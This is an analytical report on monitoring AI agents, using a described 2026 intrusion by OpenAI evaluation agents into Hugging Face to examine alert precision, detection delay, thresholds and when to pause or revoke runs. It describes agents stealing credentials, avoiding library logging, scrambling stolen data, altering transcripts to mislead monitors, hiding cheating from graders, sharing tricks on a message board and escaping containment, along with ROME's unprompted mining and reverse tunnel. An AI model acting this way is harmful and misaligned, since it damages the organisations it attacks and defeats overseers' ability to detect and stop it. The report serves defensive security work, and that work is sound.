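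High-priority cases also made up 30 of the 534, or nearly 6%, whereas misuse makes up 0.001% of calls in the invented example. A ranking that works well at 6% could still put hundreds of harmless cases ahead of actual misuse in a production log.

Unfamiliar software and a missing second factor, two of the signals in the administrator example, would seldom distinguish good runs from bad among hosted agents. Failed attempts to list identities could still help, but a harmless agent exploring after an error also produces them. Elsharkawy similarly found that the model gave too high a priority to human administrators doing legitimate maintenance with unfamiliar tools.

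### How Hugging Face found the July intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a detection system in which language models separate real signals from "the daily noise" in security data, leaving staff with fewer signals to consider. Correlating several signals then exposed the intrusion.

This approach suits a break-in with many steps, like this one. A data-processing server might run unexpected code for many harmless reasons, and an engineer might use a credential from a new place. Both events on the same server, followed by access to another cluster, are much harder to explain innocently.

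In its disclosure, the company didn't give the system's false-alarm rate, the number of signals it receives, or how often the models dismiss a signal that later proves real. It also didn't say which signals the system combined or when it first flagged the intrusion. The case shows that such a system can catch a large attack by agents, but one success can't establish its precision. The models may also have dismissed earlier signs of the same attack.

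### What each way of reducing alerts can miss

**Suppression lists.** The quickest way to silence a false alarm is to add an exception to the rule that produced it, but such exceptions tend to stay. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for its type of attack. A company may review its private lists more often, but someone must still find out whether an exception's original reason applies before removing it.

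One exception applies to a rule that flags the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software kept triggering the rule, so a maintainer exempted all accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which marks a machine's own account. An agent that deleted the same tasks using a machine account would not trigger the rule either.

Some exceptions are also easy to exploit. Of those based on a file's path or name, 64.1% would apply to any ordinary program given the right filename. An exception for agents has the same weakness if it depends on a session name that the caller supplies. An exception limited to one role, one operation and one target, with an expiry date, would leave a smaller gap. Exempting a whole security test from scanning alerts would remove the alerts that could reveal an escape from the test.

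**Higher thresholds.** Suppose a higher cut-off reduces the invented detector's false-alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.001%, but also reduces its detection rate from 90% to 60%. The team now receives 12 true alerts and 20 false ones a day, and precision rises from 8% to 38%. Missed misuse calls rise from 2 to 8 a day. The additional misses are the calls that look most ordinary, such as an agent reading slightly more files than its task requires. A higher cut-off can also delay the first alert about misuse that builds up gradually.

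Better rules can sometimes avoid this trade-off. The supercomputing centre's network monitoring tool raised no alert about an attacker who installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The centre learned of the attack by other means and then wrote a rule to detect mining. When someone later used an internal account for mining, the tool caught it with a single alert, out of 24,921 that day. A specific rule can be precise even when the centre's alerts as a whole are not, although it won't detect other kinds of misuse. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules create much more work when they don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. For agents, however, ignoring all failures would discard one of the better signs of trouble, a run that keeps trying stronger credentials after each refusal.

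A team can keep all its alerts but review the most suspicious combinations first. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that scores each alert on five properties: its severity, its rarity, whether it recurs at regular intervals, how many other alerts concern the same user or machine, and how many different rules produced them. Across eight datasets, the method ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone.

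At 92%, the average true alert has 8% of the false alerts ranked ahead of it. In the invented example, that is 16 of the 200 daily false alerts, which a small team could manage. One company network in the study produced 15,060 alerts in a week from six rules of a single tool. If 8% of those ranked ahead of the average true alert, analysts would have to read about 1,200 alerts before reaching it.

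The method also makes assumptions that may not hold for agents. It treats alerts at regular intervals as less risky, because harmless automated jobs often run on a schedule. An agent that wrongly fetches a password every night would move down the list. Many alerts about one role raise its risk score, so a hundred harmless copies of an agent sharing one role could push a single misbehaving agent under another role further down the list.

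Merging alerts can also destroy evidence. The supercomputing centre's tool summarises a scan of many machines in one alert without listing them. Yang and colleagues could identify the targets of only 52% of 14.4 million alerts about attempted attacks without searching separate connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

**Model-based triage.** A language model can read an alert together with the agent's task and recent changes, and many harmless causes are clear only from that combination. However, the log may include text that agents wrote, such as folder names and search terms, which could mislead the model. Models can also refuse the work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A triage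 system with the same filters could fail on the most important alerts unless it passes every refusal to a person.

Analysts may also trust a model's conclusions too readily. In a survey of 444 security staff, 79% used AI tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Crowley warns of convincing output that nobody has the expertise to challenge. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a long-term study of a working security centre, where analysts used language models to gather context but made the final decisions themselves. That study advises having the models present evidence instead of recommendations.

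If a model closes alerts by itself, a team can at least review the dismissed alerts for mistakes. Suppose the model dismisses 95% of the 200 false alerts in the invented example and 10% of the 18 true ones. Analysts then receive about 16 true alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 62%. The dismissed alerts include about two true ones a day among 190 false ones, or roughly 1 in 100. Reviewing 100 random dismissals gives about a 60% chance of finding at least one mistake. Finding misuse by sampling the full log would be far slower, since only 1 call in 100,000 is misuse. But reviewing dismissals can't reveal the two misuse calls a day that never set off an alert.

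## Why alerts come late and how long a response takes

Reducing false alarms helps only if real alerts arrive in time to prevent harm. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. Much of the delay in such cases can also come before anyone receives an alert.

### Seven stages from action to containment

Detection delay runs from the harmful action until the detector sends its alert. Everything after that is response time.

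| Stage | Common cause of delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The service logs the call | Logging is off for that kind of call | CloudTrail omits file reads by default |
| The log reaches the detector | The service sends entries in batches | About 5 minutes on average for CloudTrail |
| The detector gathers enough evidence | Each call looks normal by itself | About 4 hours in the example below |
| The detector sends the alert | The detector runs on a schedule | Every 5 minutes for Elastic's rule on agent roles |
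| Someone reads it | Backlog, nights and weekends | The alert of 19 July came early on a Sunday in San Francisco |
| Someone decides what to do | Nobody is sure who may stop the run | The advice on 27 June to let the run continue |
| Staff stop the run and withdraw its access | Many copies and stolen keys | OpenAI shut down an overlooked model version on 29 July |

AWS gives the five-minute figure for CloudTrail but does not guarantee it. GuardDuty normally reports a new finding within about five minutes. If the same activity recurs, GuardDuty adds it to the existing finding and by default sends an update only every six hours. An analyst who dismisses the first notice may not learn for hours that the activity has continued. Microsoft's risk detections for agents can be delayed by up to 48 hours, so they are more useful for investigation than for stopping a run.

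Suppose an agent makes one call that is suspicious enough to set off an alert by itself. Delivery takes five minutes, and a rule that runs every five minutes adds two and a half on average, so the alert goes out after seven or eight minutes. The human stages can easily take longer. For example, Prophet Security's average for a thorough investigation is 75 minutes.

Agents can also slow down the reading stage by setting off many alerts at once. Elastic warns that an intrusion by an agent can produce many related alerts on one machine within minutes. It sells a tool that uses a language model to merge these alerts into one account of the attack, and it demonstrated the tool on a replay of the Hugging Face intrusion built from public reports and mock data. The replay shows that the tool can assemble such an account, but not how soon it would have done so from Hugging Face's real logs.

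### Actions that leave no usable record

If a service doesn't log an action, a detector that relies on the log can never send an alert about it. Investigators can learn of the action only from other evidence, such as a changed file or another company's records.

Hugging Face needed such evidence in July. The agents had taken over a code-testing sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and directed the attack from there. Hugging Face's systems could not have recorded what the agents did inside that sandbox. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while they were stopping the intrusion. They matched those logs with Hugging Face's own to reconstruct the attack.

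The agents also reduced the available evidence. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, describes how they returned results over basic network connections to avoid the logging built into common software libraries. When they joined Hugging Face's private network, they ran the network software in a mode that kept its identity only in memory and sent no logs to its vendor.

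Some evidence was in the logs but unreadable, because the agents had compressed and scrambled their data. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the IT company noze, a simple text search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the key. A detector that searches for passwords in plain text would have missed most of the theft, however quickly it received the logs.

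OpenAI found that models in its evaluations sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. These attempts are a good reason to keep such logs where the agent cannot write to them.

Average detection delay can hide these gaps because it leaves out actions that never cause an alert. Suppose a detector sends alerts after ten minutes for 20 of 100 known harmful actions and misses the other 80. Its average delay is ten minutes, but it detects only 20% of the harmful actions within an hour. The percentage detected within an hour is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the detector.

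### The trade between speed and false alarms

Each time an agent reads a secret, the read may be ordinary for its role even when the total is too high, so the detector has to wait until the count is hard to explain by chance. A cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this by adding up evidence from one period to the next.

Suppose a role normally reads 2 secrets an hour, and the security team wants to know if the rate rises to 6. Let λ₀ be the normal hourly rate, λ₁ the higher rate, and xₜ the number of reads in hour t. The score after that hour is:

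Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀))

The formula assumes that the reads follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The amount added each hour measures how much better the higher rate fits the count than the normal rate does, which in this example is 1.10 × xₜ − 4. An hour with 2 reads lowers the score by 1.8, and an hour with 6 raises it by 2.6. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a negative score that would hide a later rise.

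The detector sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold, h. For one role, the average time between false alarms is at least eʰ hours. If the organisation has 1,000 such roles and accepts one false alarm a day overall, each role may cause one every 1,000 days, or 24,000 hours. The threshold is therefore:

h = ln(24,000) ≈ 10.1

The approximate delay is the threshold divided by the average hourly increase in the score after the rate has risen:

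delay ≈ h / [λ₁ × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)] = 10.1 / 2.59 ≈ 3.9 hours

If the agent reads exactly 6 secrets every hour, the score rises from 0 to 2.6, 5.2, 7.8 and then 10.4, which triggers the alert at the end of the fourth hour. With real counts the delay varies, and the average delay is a little longer than the formula gives because the score usually overshoots the threshold.

Allowing fewer false alarms increases the delay, though not by much:

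| False alarms allowed across 1,000 roles | Threshold | Approximate delay | Extra secrets read before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 6.9 | 2.7 hours | 11 |
| One a day | 10.1 | 3.9 hours | 16 |
| One a week | 12.0 | 4.6 hours | 19 |
| One every 30 days | 13.5 | 5.2 hours | 21 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth delays alerts by only about 53 minutes. A team that now tolerates one false alarm an hour could reduce that to one a day if it accepted alerts an hour and a quarter later, which may be worthwhile if analysts have begun to ignore them.

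The size of the rise has a much greater effect. If the rate goes from 2 to 3 reads an hour, a test designed for that rise takes about 47 hours to raise an alert, with the same allowance for false alarms. By then the agent has read about 47 extra secrets, compared with 16 at 6 an hour, so a slower agent can take more before an alert. The test designed for 6 reads an hour might never detect the slower agent, because at 3 an hour the score falls on average.

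A fast agent is easier to detect. Thirteen reads in one hour are enough to set off the original test, and OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets on 19 July, but the detector counts reads only at the end of each hour. If it updates every minute, it needs a threshold of about 14.2 to keep the same guarantee against false alarms, and 13 reads within one minute are still enough to set it off. With that threshold, the formula gives a delay of about 5.5 hours in detecting the rise to 6 reads an hour, so a team may want one detector for bursts and another for gradual changes.

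These figures assume the reads are independent. Parallel copies and retries break that assumption, so the actual number of false alarms could be much higher than one a day. Testing the threshold on past logs would show by how much.

Tripwires avoid most of this wait. A team can plant a fake password that no task requires. Agents would normally almost never read it, so a single read is strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI says it is adding deception-based tripwires to its research environment. However, a tripwire helps only if the agent finds it, and a harmless agent exploring after an error might also read it.

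### How many actions fit into a delay

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, just under 108 hours. That is an average of about 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. Activity was very uneven. By noze's daily count, the agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

| Delay | Actions at the average pace | Actions at the pace of 11 July |
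|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14 | 27 |
| 30 minutes | 82 | 160 |
| 1 hour | 163 | 320 |
| 4 hours | 650 | 1,280 |

These are averages for the whole campaign, in which many agents worked at the same time. They are minimum figures, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. Roughly 4,900 of the recovered actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed leak of settings from Hugging Face's servers.

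The number of actions is a poor measure of harm. Hugging Face said that most of the actions "went nowhere", according to Fortune (2026). Hatagale writes that only 56, about 0.3%, took data out, and that the agents used one stolen credential to gain administrator control of two clusters within a second. An alert that comes five minutes sooner may prevent a great deal of harm or none, depending on the stage of the attack.

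Hatagale suggests replaying the recovered actions through a company's own detectors and recording which action first triggers an alert. Unlike an average delay, this would show whether the alert comes before or after an important credential is stolen. He adds that the test should include ordinary jobs, since a detector that fires on the first action might fire on everything else too.

On 11 July, an agent ran its first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. According to noze, the agents had created a container with control of its host machine by 19:53. They gained administrator access across several clusters at 22:43, although OpenAI puts that closer to midnight. An alert four hours after the first command would have come too late to prevent the takeover of the host, but it would have left more than two and a half hours to prevent the wider access.

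### Signals and pages at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's detectors reacted during the attack, but its staff did not receive an urgent page in time. Published summaries of the company's timeline disagree about why. According to noze, several layers of the security system produced signals, but the company failed to connect them and did not raise the severity of the alerts. Hatagale writes that the system did connect the signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team.

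Which stage needs repair depends on which account is right. If nobody connected the signals, the delay arose while the detector was gathering evidence. If the system connected them but didn't page anyone, the delay arose at the notification stage, after the evidence was ready. Hugging Face wrote in its 16 July disclosure that correlated signals had flagged the compromise, which fits Hatagale's account better. The system could also have connected the signals late, in which case both accounts may be partly right.

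Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The attack's busiest day was a Saturday, so weekend cover may have been part of the problem. But the new rule depends on the system rating the signal correctly. According to both accounts, the system rated it too low in July, so faster paging alone would not have woken anyone.

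Neither noze nor Hatagale gives the time of the first signal or the first page, but the confirmed times set an outer limit. Hugging Face's server first leaked settings at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last recovered action came 57 hours and 36 minutes later, after the security team had cut network access. By the start of 13 July, the agents had taken about 94% of the recovered actions.

skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's explanation that defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new routes. Each failed attempt gave them another record to interpret, but a rule that counts refusals could have used those attempts as evidence. For instance, OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's systems denied one agent's attempts to use a server's temporary credentials to read wider lists and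 secrets from a cluster.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI has connected the monitors that read its models' reasoning to a system that notifies security and research staff. Under its new rules, the company aims to send the notice within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those about violations of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

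OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to OpenAI's wording, the pause is left to staff, although CyberScoop's article on the report describes it as automatic. OpenAI is still building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page.

Under this rule, responders would have needed to show that the alert was false to let the run continue on 27 June. They could not have done so, because the alert described real activity. However, the rule would have applied only if they had considered activity in a hacking test serious enough.

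The two limits add up to an hour. If the alert of 19 July had fallen under these rules, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents stole the 956 secrets. But the hour starts only when a person or system flags the activity, so it excludes the hours a detector may spend gathering evidence. The first 30 minutes are also only a goal.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day earlier, but it is unclear which event it counts as the start of the breach. If the breach started with the first leaked settings, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come at least five hours before an agent found and shared the 14 Hugging Face credentials. If it started with the first command on a server, the page could have come several hours after the agents had the credentials. In either case, staff would have had time to stop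 the runs.

The agents' own words give the claim some support. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes one agent calling an attack with a leaked token "arguably unauthorized" before adding, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." A monitor that reads such a sentence doesn't need to wait for an unusual pattern of calls. However, OpenAI does not describe how it ran this retrospective test, and it chose the monitor's current settings after it knew what had happened. A fairer test would also run the monitor on months of ordinary work, without telling the reviewers which runs belonged to the attack.

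Before July, OpenAI had concentrated this kind of monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. This would address the main gap in July's monitoring, though the method would work less well if future models stopped writing their intentions so openly.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Requiring proof that an alert is false makes sense when misuse could cost much more than a pause. Let p be the probability that the alert describes misuse. Let C be the cost of pausing a harmless run and L the loss that a pause would avoid if the run is misusing its access. The expected cost of pausing is (1 − p) × C, while the expected cost of letting the run continue is p × L. Pausing is cheaper when:

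(1 − p) × C < p × L

which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose pausing one run costs $200 in delayed work and would avoid a $20,000 loss if the alert is correct. Pausing is worthwhile when the alert's precision is above 200/20,200, or about 1%. The 8.3% precision in the earlier example is enough to justify a pause, even though about 11 of every 12 pauses would interrupt harmless work. At that precision, pausing is worthwhile if the loss avoided is more than about 11 times the cost of the pause.

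L includes only future harm. If the agents have already copied the data and left, a pause prevents none of the harm from that theft, so L is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. By 19 July the Hugging Face breach had reached this point, but much of the harm to OpenAI's own systems was still avoidable. A responder therefore needs some idea of how far the activity has gone, as well as how likely it is to be misuse.

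The same calculation applies when responders decide whether to pause a run before investigating or let it continue during the half hour the investigation takes. C is the cost of a 30-minute pause, and L is the harm the agents could do in that time. At the pace of 11 July, agents could take about 160 actions in half an hour, so an investigator who suspects they are using stolen credentials has good reason to pause the run first. If the alert is about a slightly unusual file read, the pause can probably wait.

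The method's weak point is its inputs. Nobody can estimate p well for a new kind of behaviour, and a few very large losses may dominate the average value of L. The organisation that a pause would delay may also not be the one that bears the loss. In July, pausing the evaluation would have delayed OpenAI, while much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

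### Automatic revocation

An organisation can remove the human stages by letting a detector revoke an agent's access immediately. This is attractive when an agent acts every 11 seconds, too fast for any responder to keep up. But a false alarm then interrupts work before anyone has checked the alert, and the harm depends on how many workloads share the access.

AWS lets an administrator deny all requests from sessions of a role that began before a chosen time. If 100 runs share the role, this cuts off all of them, even if the other 99 were behaving normally. In the earlier example, that raises the cost from $200 to $20,000 and the precision needed to justify acting from about 1% to 50%. An alert with a precision of 8.3% therefore justifies pausing one run but not revoking the shared role. Separate roles reduce the cost of automatic action and make anomalies easier to see.

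OpenAI's response shows how much containment can disrupt legitimate work. On 20 July it initially denied outbound network access to every workload in the research environment that had hosted the evaluation. It also blocked that environment's access to Artifactory, so researchers with unrelated work could no longer fetch software through it. These measures were reasonable once OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of the environment, but a detector that imposed them after every alert would make research almost impossible.

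Revocation may also fail to contain the agent. On 9 July, agents obtained Artifactory access tokens that were valid for a year, and on 13 July other agents stole the key that signs administrator credentials. Anyone with that key can create a new credential after losing the old one, so responders have to replace the key as well. At Hugging Face, the agents had programs on 11 machines that restarted one another, and Hatagale notes that deleting individual containers would not have stopped them. The agents also communicated through more than 100 single-use addresses on public services, so blocking one address had little effect.

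A harmless agent that suddenly loses access may search for another credential, as some agents have done after an ordinary refusal. Pausing the agent's process before revoking its access prevents this. Pausing also preserves more evidence than deleting the machine, which destroys whatever the agent stored only in memory.

A compromise is to let the detector take only small, reversible steps by itself. It might pause one run, or deny requests to create credentials while still allowing file reads. It would then page someone to decide what else to do. OpenAI is developing tools that would let staff halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. Such tools could have shortened the final stage in July, when responders had to find and stop many related runs.

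### Delays in other activity and incidents

OpenAI's report allows a comparison of several acts by its agents before and during the July breach. The delays below run to the first notice that OpenAI reports, and its staff may have noticed some of them earlier:

| Activity | Started | First reported notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in Artifactory | 12 May | Around 26 May | About two weeks |
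| Replacement of a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache | 9 July | On or after 19 July | At least 10 days |
| Forged administrator credential | 13 July | On or after 19 July | At least 6 days |

The second case could have become much more serious. Agents had arranged for Artifactory to supply their own software image under the name of a trusted one, so that a test machine would run their commands. OpenAI found no sign that any workload had used the false image, so the long delay may have caused no harm. But another machine could have requested the image before anyone noticed.

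Other companies' cases suggest that long delays are not unique to OpenAI. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The disclosure came at least three months after those evaluations began, but Anthropic may have discovered the breaches well before it announced them, so this gap is only an upper limit on its detection delay.

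ITPro reports that OpenAI's incident led to similar admissions from Anthropic and Meta, and it links misconfigurations in incidents at all three companies to Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. When an outside firm runs an evaluation, the developer may have to request some of the logs from that firm before it can investigate. A contract can shorten that step by requiring the firm to send its logs continuously and by naming the person on each side who may stop the test.

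## Alerts set off by something other than the harm they reveal

Investigators following up an alert can find a harm that had no part in setting it off. The alert of 19 July concerned calls inside OpenAI's systems, but the investigation uncovered a breach on another company's servers that had ended six days earlier. Investigators have to separate what the alert was about from the harm they found in order to judge what the discovery proves about the detector.

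### Trigger, cause, explanation and harm

The trigger is the activity that met the detector's condition. The cause is whatever led to it, such as an agent's search for a password. The explanation is what responders first believe caused the activity, and the harm is the damage the investigation eventually finds.

Suppose an agent copies a company's customer database to an outside server. Each of these alerts might reach the security team in the same week:

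| Situation | Trigger | Cause | First explanation | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Another agent's first call to a translation service | The owner asked for a report in French | A newly approved tool | None |
| A different act by the same agent | A request to list all access keys | The agent wants wider access | An agent outside its task | The copying, which ended a day earlier |
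| A side effect | The database stops responding | The copying overloads it | Unusually heavy load | The copying |
| A true alert with the wrong explanation | A large transfer to an unknown address | The copying | A misconfigured backup job | The copying |

In the last case the detector worked, but staff who repair the backup job will leave the agent running. Staff who correctly explain an alert may still make a bad decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on 27 June, responders traced the alert to agents moving through the network, but on-call staff still decided that the evaluation could continue.

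Responders can also identify the right agents but mistake their aim. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later read the agents' messages and transcripts and found a different main motive. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up their message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR understands that the scorer made no such check. A responder who accepted the first account might have guarded the solutions and neglected the scorer's code and logs.

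### A test for chance detection

A detector covers a harm if its alert would have fired had the harm happened alone. Otherwise, the detector only happened to be useful. In the invented example, the alert about the large transfer passes this test. The alert about access keys fails because the agent could have copied the database without listing any keys. The alert about the unresponsive database passes only if the agent copies fast enough to overload it.

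The agents had held administrator access for just over eight days before their traffic brought Artifactory down, so the 5 July alert would probably not have fired if they had used that access quietly. The Hugging Face breach alone would almost certainly not have triggered the 19 July alert, which concerned calls inside OpenAI's systems days after the breach had ended.

Neither answer is certain, because OpenAI hasn't published the detection rules. For example, if the monitoring on 5 July was set to flag new administrator accounts instead of an outage, the alert could have been a late detection of the compromise itself.

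The events of 19 July may not be fully separate from the earlier intrusion, since agents in one of that day's two runs used key material left over from it. If that run set off the alert, the alert was partly a delayed consequence of the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the trigger as unusual activity "involving Artifactory credentials", which fits that run slightly better than the other, though the phrase may be a loose summary.

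### Did the alert show that the monitoring worked?

In its 21 July statement, OpenAI described the break-in at Hugging Face and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A simple argument from this is that the monitoring worked because a genuine alert led to the discovery.

The claim that there was a genuine alert is well supported, though mostly by OpenAI's own account. METR did not examine the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's investigation, so its review neither confirms nor contradicts what OpenAI says about the alert. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings but does not say whether the alert was among them.

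According to OpenAI, the alert prompted an investigation that turned up Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI then took to Hugging Face. But OpenAI also says Hugging Face reported that the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory had appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation, so Hugging Face could have traced the attack to OpenAI without the alert, perhaps only a few days later. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether it had recognised whose it was.

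Whether the final premise holds depends on what the monitoring was for. It had some success in detecting attacks on OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI describes agents targeting its internal networks from 13 July, six days before the alert. It failed to detect the Hugging Face breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the monitoring inadequate because OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. That criticism is fair for the breach, but not for the earlier alerts, which reached responders in time for them to act. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its article of the same day that they "should have".

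The argument also relies on a selected sample. People can cite the alert of 19 July because it fired, but a harm without a lucky alert may never be discovered. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that its continuing review was finding a small number of cases in which models had used publicly exposed credentials on other services, including during other evaluations. OpenAI attributes these findings to the review and mentions no alert. A list of discoveries that began with an alert would omit such cases.

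The evidence supports a narrower conclusion: the monitoring produced a useful lead, and staff followed it.

### Catching agents through any of their acts

Defenders of broad monitoring can reply that it was never meant to have a separate detector for every harm. An agent that strays from its task usually does many unusual things, any of which can expose it.

The arithmetic supports this. Suppose an agent performs n side acts, each with an independent chance p of setting off an alert. The chance of at least one alert is:

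P(at least one alert) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent performs 20 side acts and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A detector that misses 95% of individual acts can therefore catch this agent more often than not. An agent that performs only one side act has a 95% chance of escaping notice.

The alert may also come too late. If the agent does the harm after its tenth side act, the chance of an alert before then is only 40%. In another 24% of cases, the first alert comes after the harm and can help only with the investigation.

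The calculation assumes that the acts are independent, but they often share a blind spot. If a service doesn't send its log to the detector, for example, the detector will miss everything the agent does there. The next table keeps the average chance of an alert at 5% per act and changes only how often a blind spot hides all of them:

| Chance that a blind spot hides every act | Chance of an alert per act otherwise | At least one alert in 20 acts | At least one alert in 200 acts |
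|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

If a detector may have a blind spot, more misbehaviour barely raises the chance of an alert. Adding a second detector raises it more, provided that the second reads a different log and fails for unrelated reasons. When each detector has a 50% chance of a blind spot, adding the second raises the chance of an alert from 44% to 69%, whereas doubling the number of side acts to 40 raises it only to 49%.

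The events of July suggest a large shared blind spot. According to METR, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no alert from its own systems during those days. If each message or file had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off an alert, the chance of no alerts would have been about 1 in 1,100. Unless OpenAI left some alerts out of its report, its detectors were almost unable to pick up activity on the board.

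OpenAI says the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations, a gap that affected all these agents. There may have been other gaps. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report in which one unnamed person described disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish a link with the July attack, so this is weak evidence about July, but disconnecting a monitor would hide every later act that only that monitor could detect.

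Agents can also create a blind spot in monitoring and share it with each other. METR found that agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small. As far as OpenAI could tell, the logs its monitors read were unaffected. If a trick did work on those logs, agents could spread it through a message board, which would lower the chance of detection for all of them at once.

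### Coincidence in time

An alert soon after a breach can look connected to it even if the two have nothing to do with each other. Suppose unrelated alerts arrive at random at an average rate of two a week. The chance of at least one in the eight days after any chosen event is:

1 − e^(−8 × 2/7) ≈ 90%

The same would be true of the eight days after a product launch or a public holiday. Even if a real connection always produced an alert within eight days, an alert in that period would be only 1.1 times as likely with a connection as without one. If unrelated alerts came once every 30 days, the chance of one occurring in those eight days by coincidence would fall to 23%, and an alert would be about 4.3 times as likely with a connection as without one.

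The alert of 19 July came just under eight days after the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it normally receives, so outsiders cannot tell how surprising that interval was. The alert is linked to the command by credentials and infrastructure that appeared in both companies' evidence.

Timing is much better evidence when the match is close and happens repeatedly. If an agent runs code a fifth of the time, five unrelated alerts at independent times would all fall within those periods only once in 3,125 cases. Five alerts in one burst would be little better evidence than one.

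### Firewall alerts during the training of ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), which presents the open-source agent model ROME, describes a case in which repeated matches helped correct a wrong explanation. ROME's developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and receives rewards for successful ones.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. An agent in training was responsible, but the team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured controls on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder. This was reasonable, since intruders often mine cryptocurrency on computers they have taken over. However, correcting the firewall settings or searching for an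 intruder would not have stopped the agent.

The violations recurred across several runs without a clear pattern. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The paper does not report how much of the time the agent was doing this, and the overlap is weaker evidence if it was most of the time. The model's logs were more conclusive because they showed the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic.

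The agent had diverted training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. A reverse tunnel lets someone outside a network send commands into it, and filters on incoming traffic may not stop it because the connection is made from inside. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

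The mining probably passes the counterfactual test, because traffic consistent with mining was among the triggers. Whether the tunnel passes is less clear, because *Let It Flow* does not say if the tunnel set off its own alert. The team may have found it only because they were already investigating the other traffic.

### A second phone at FireEye

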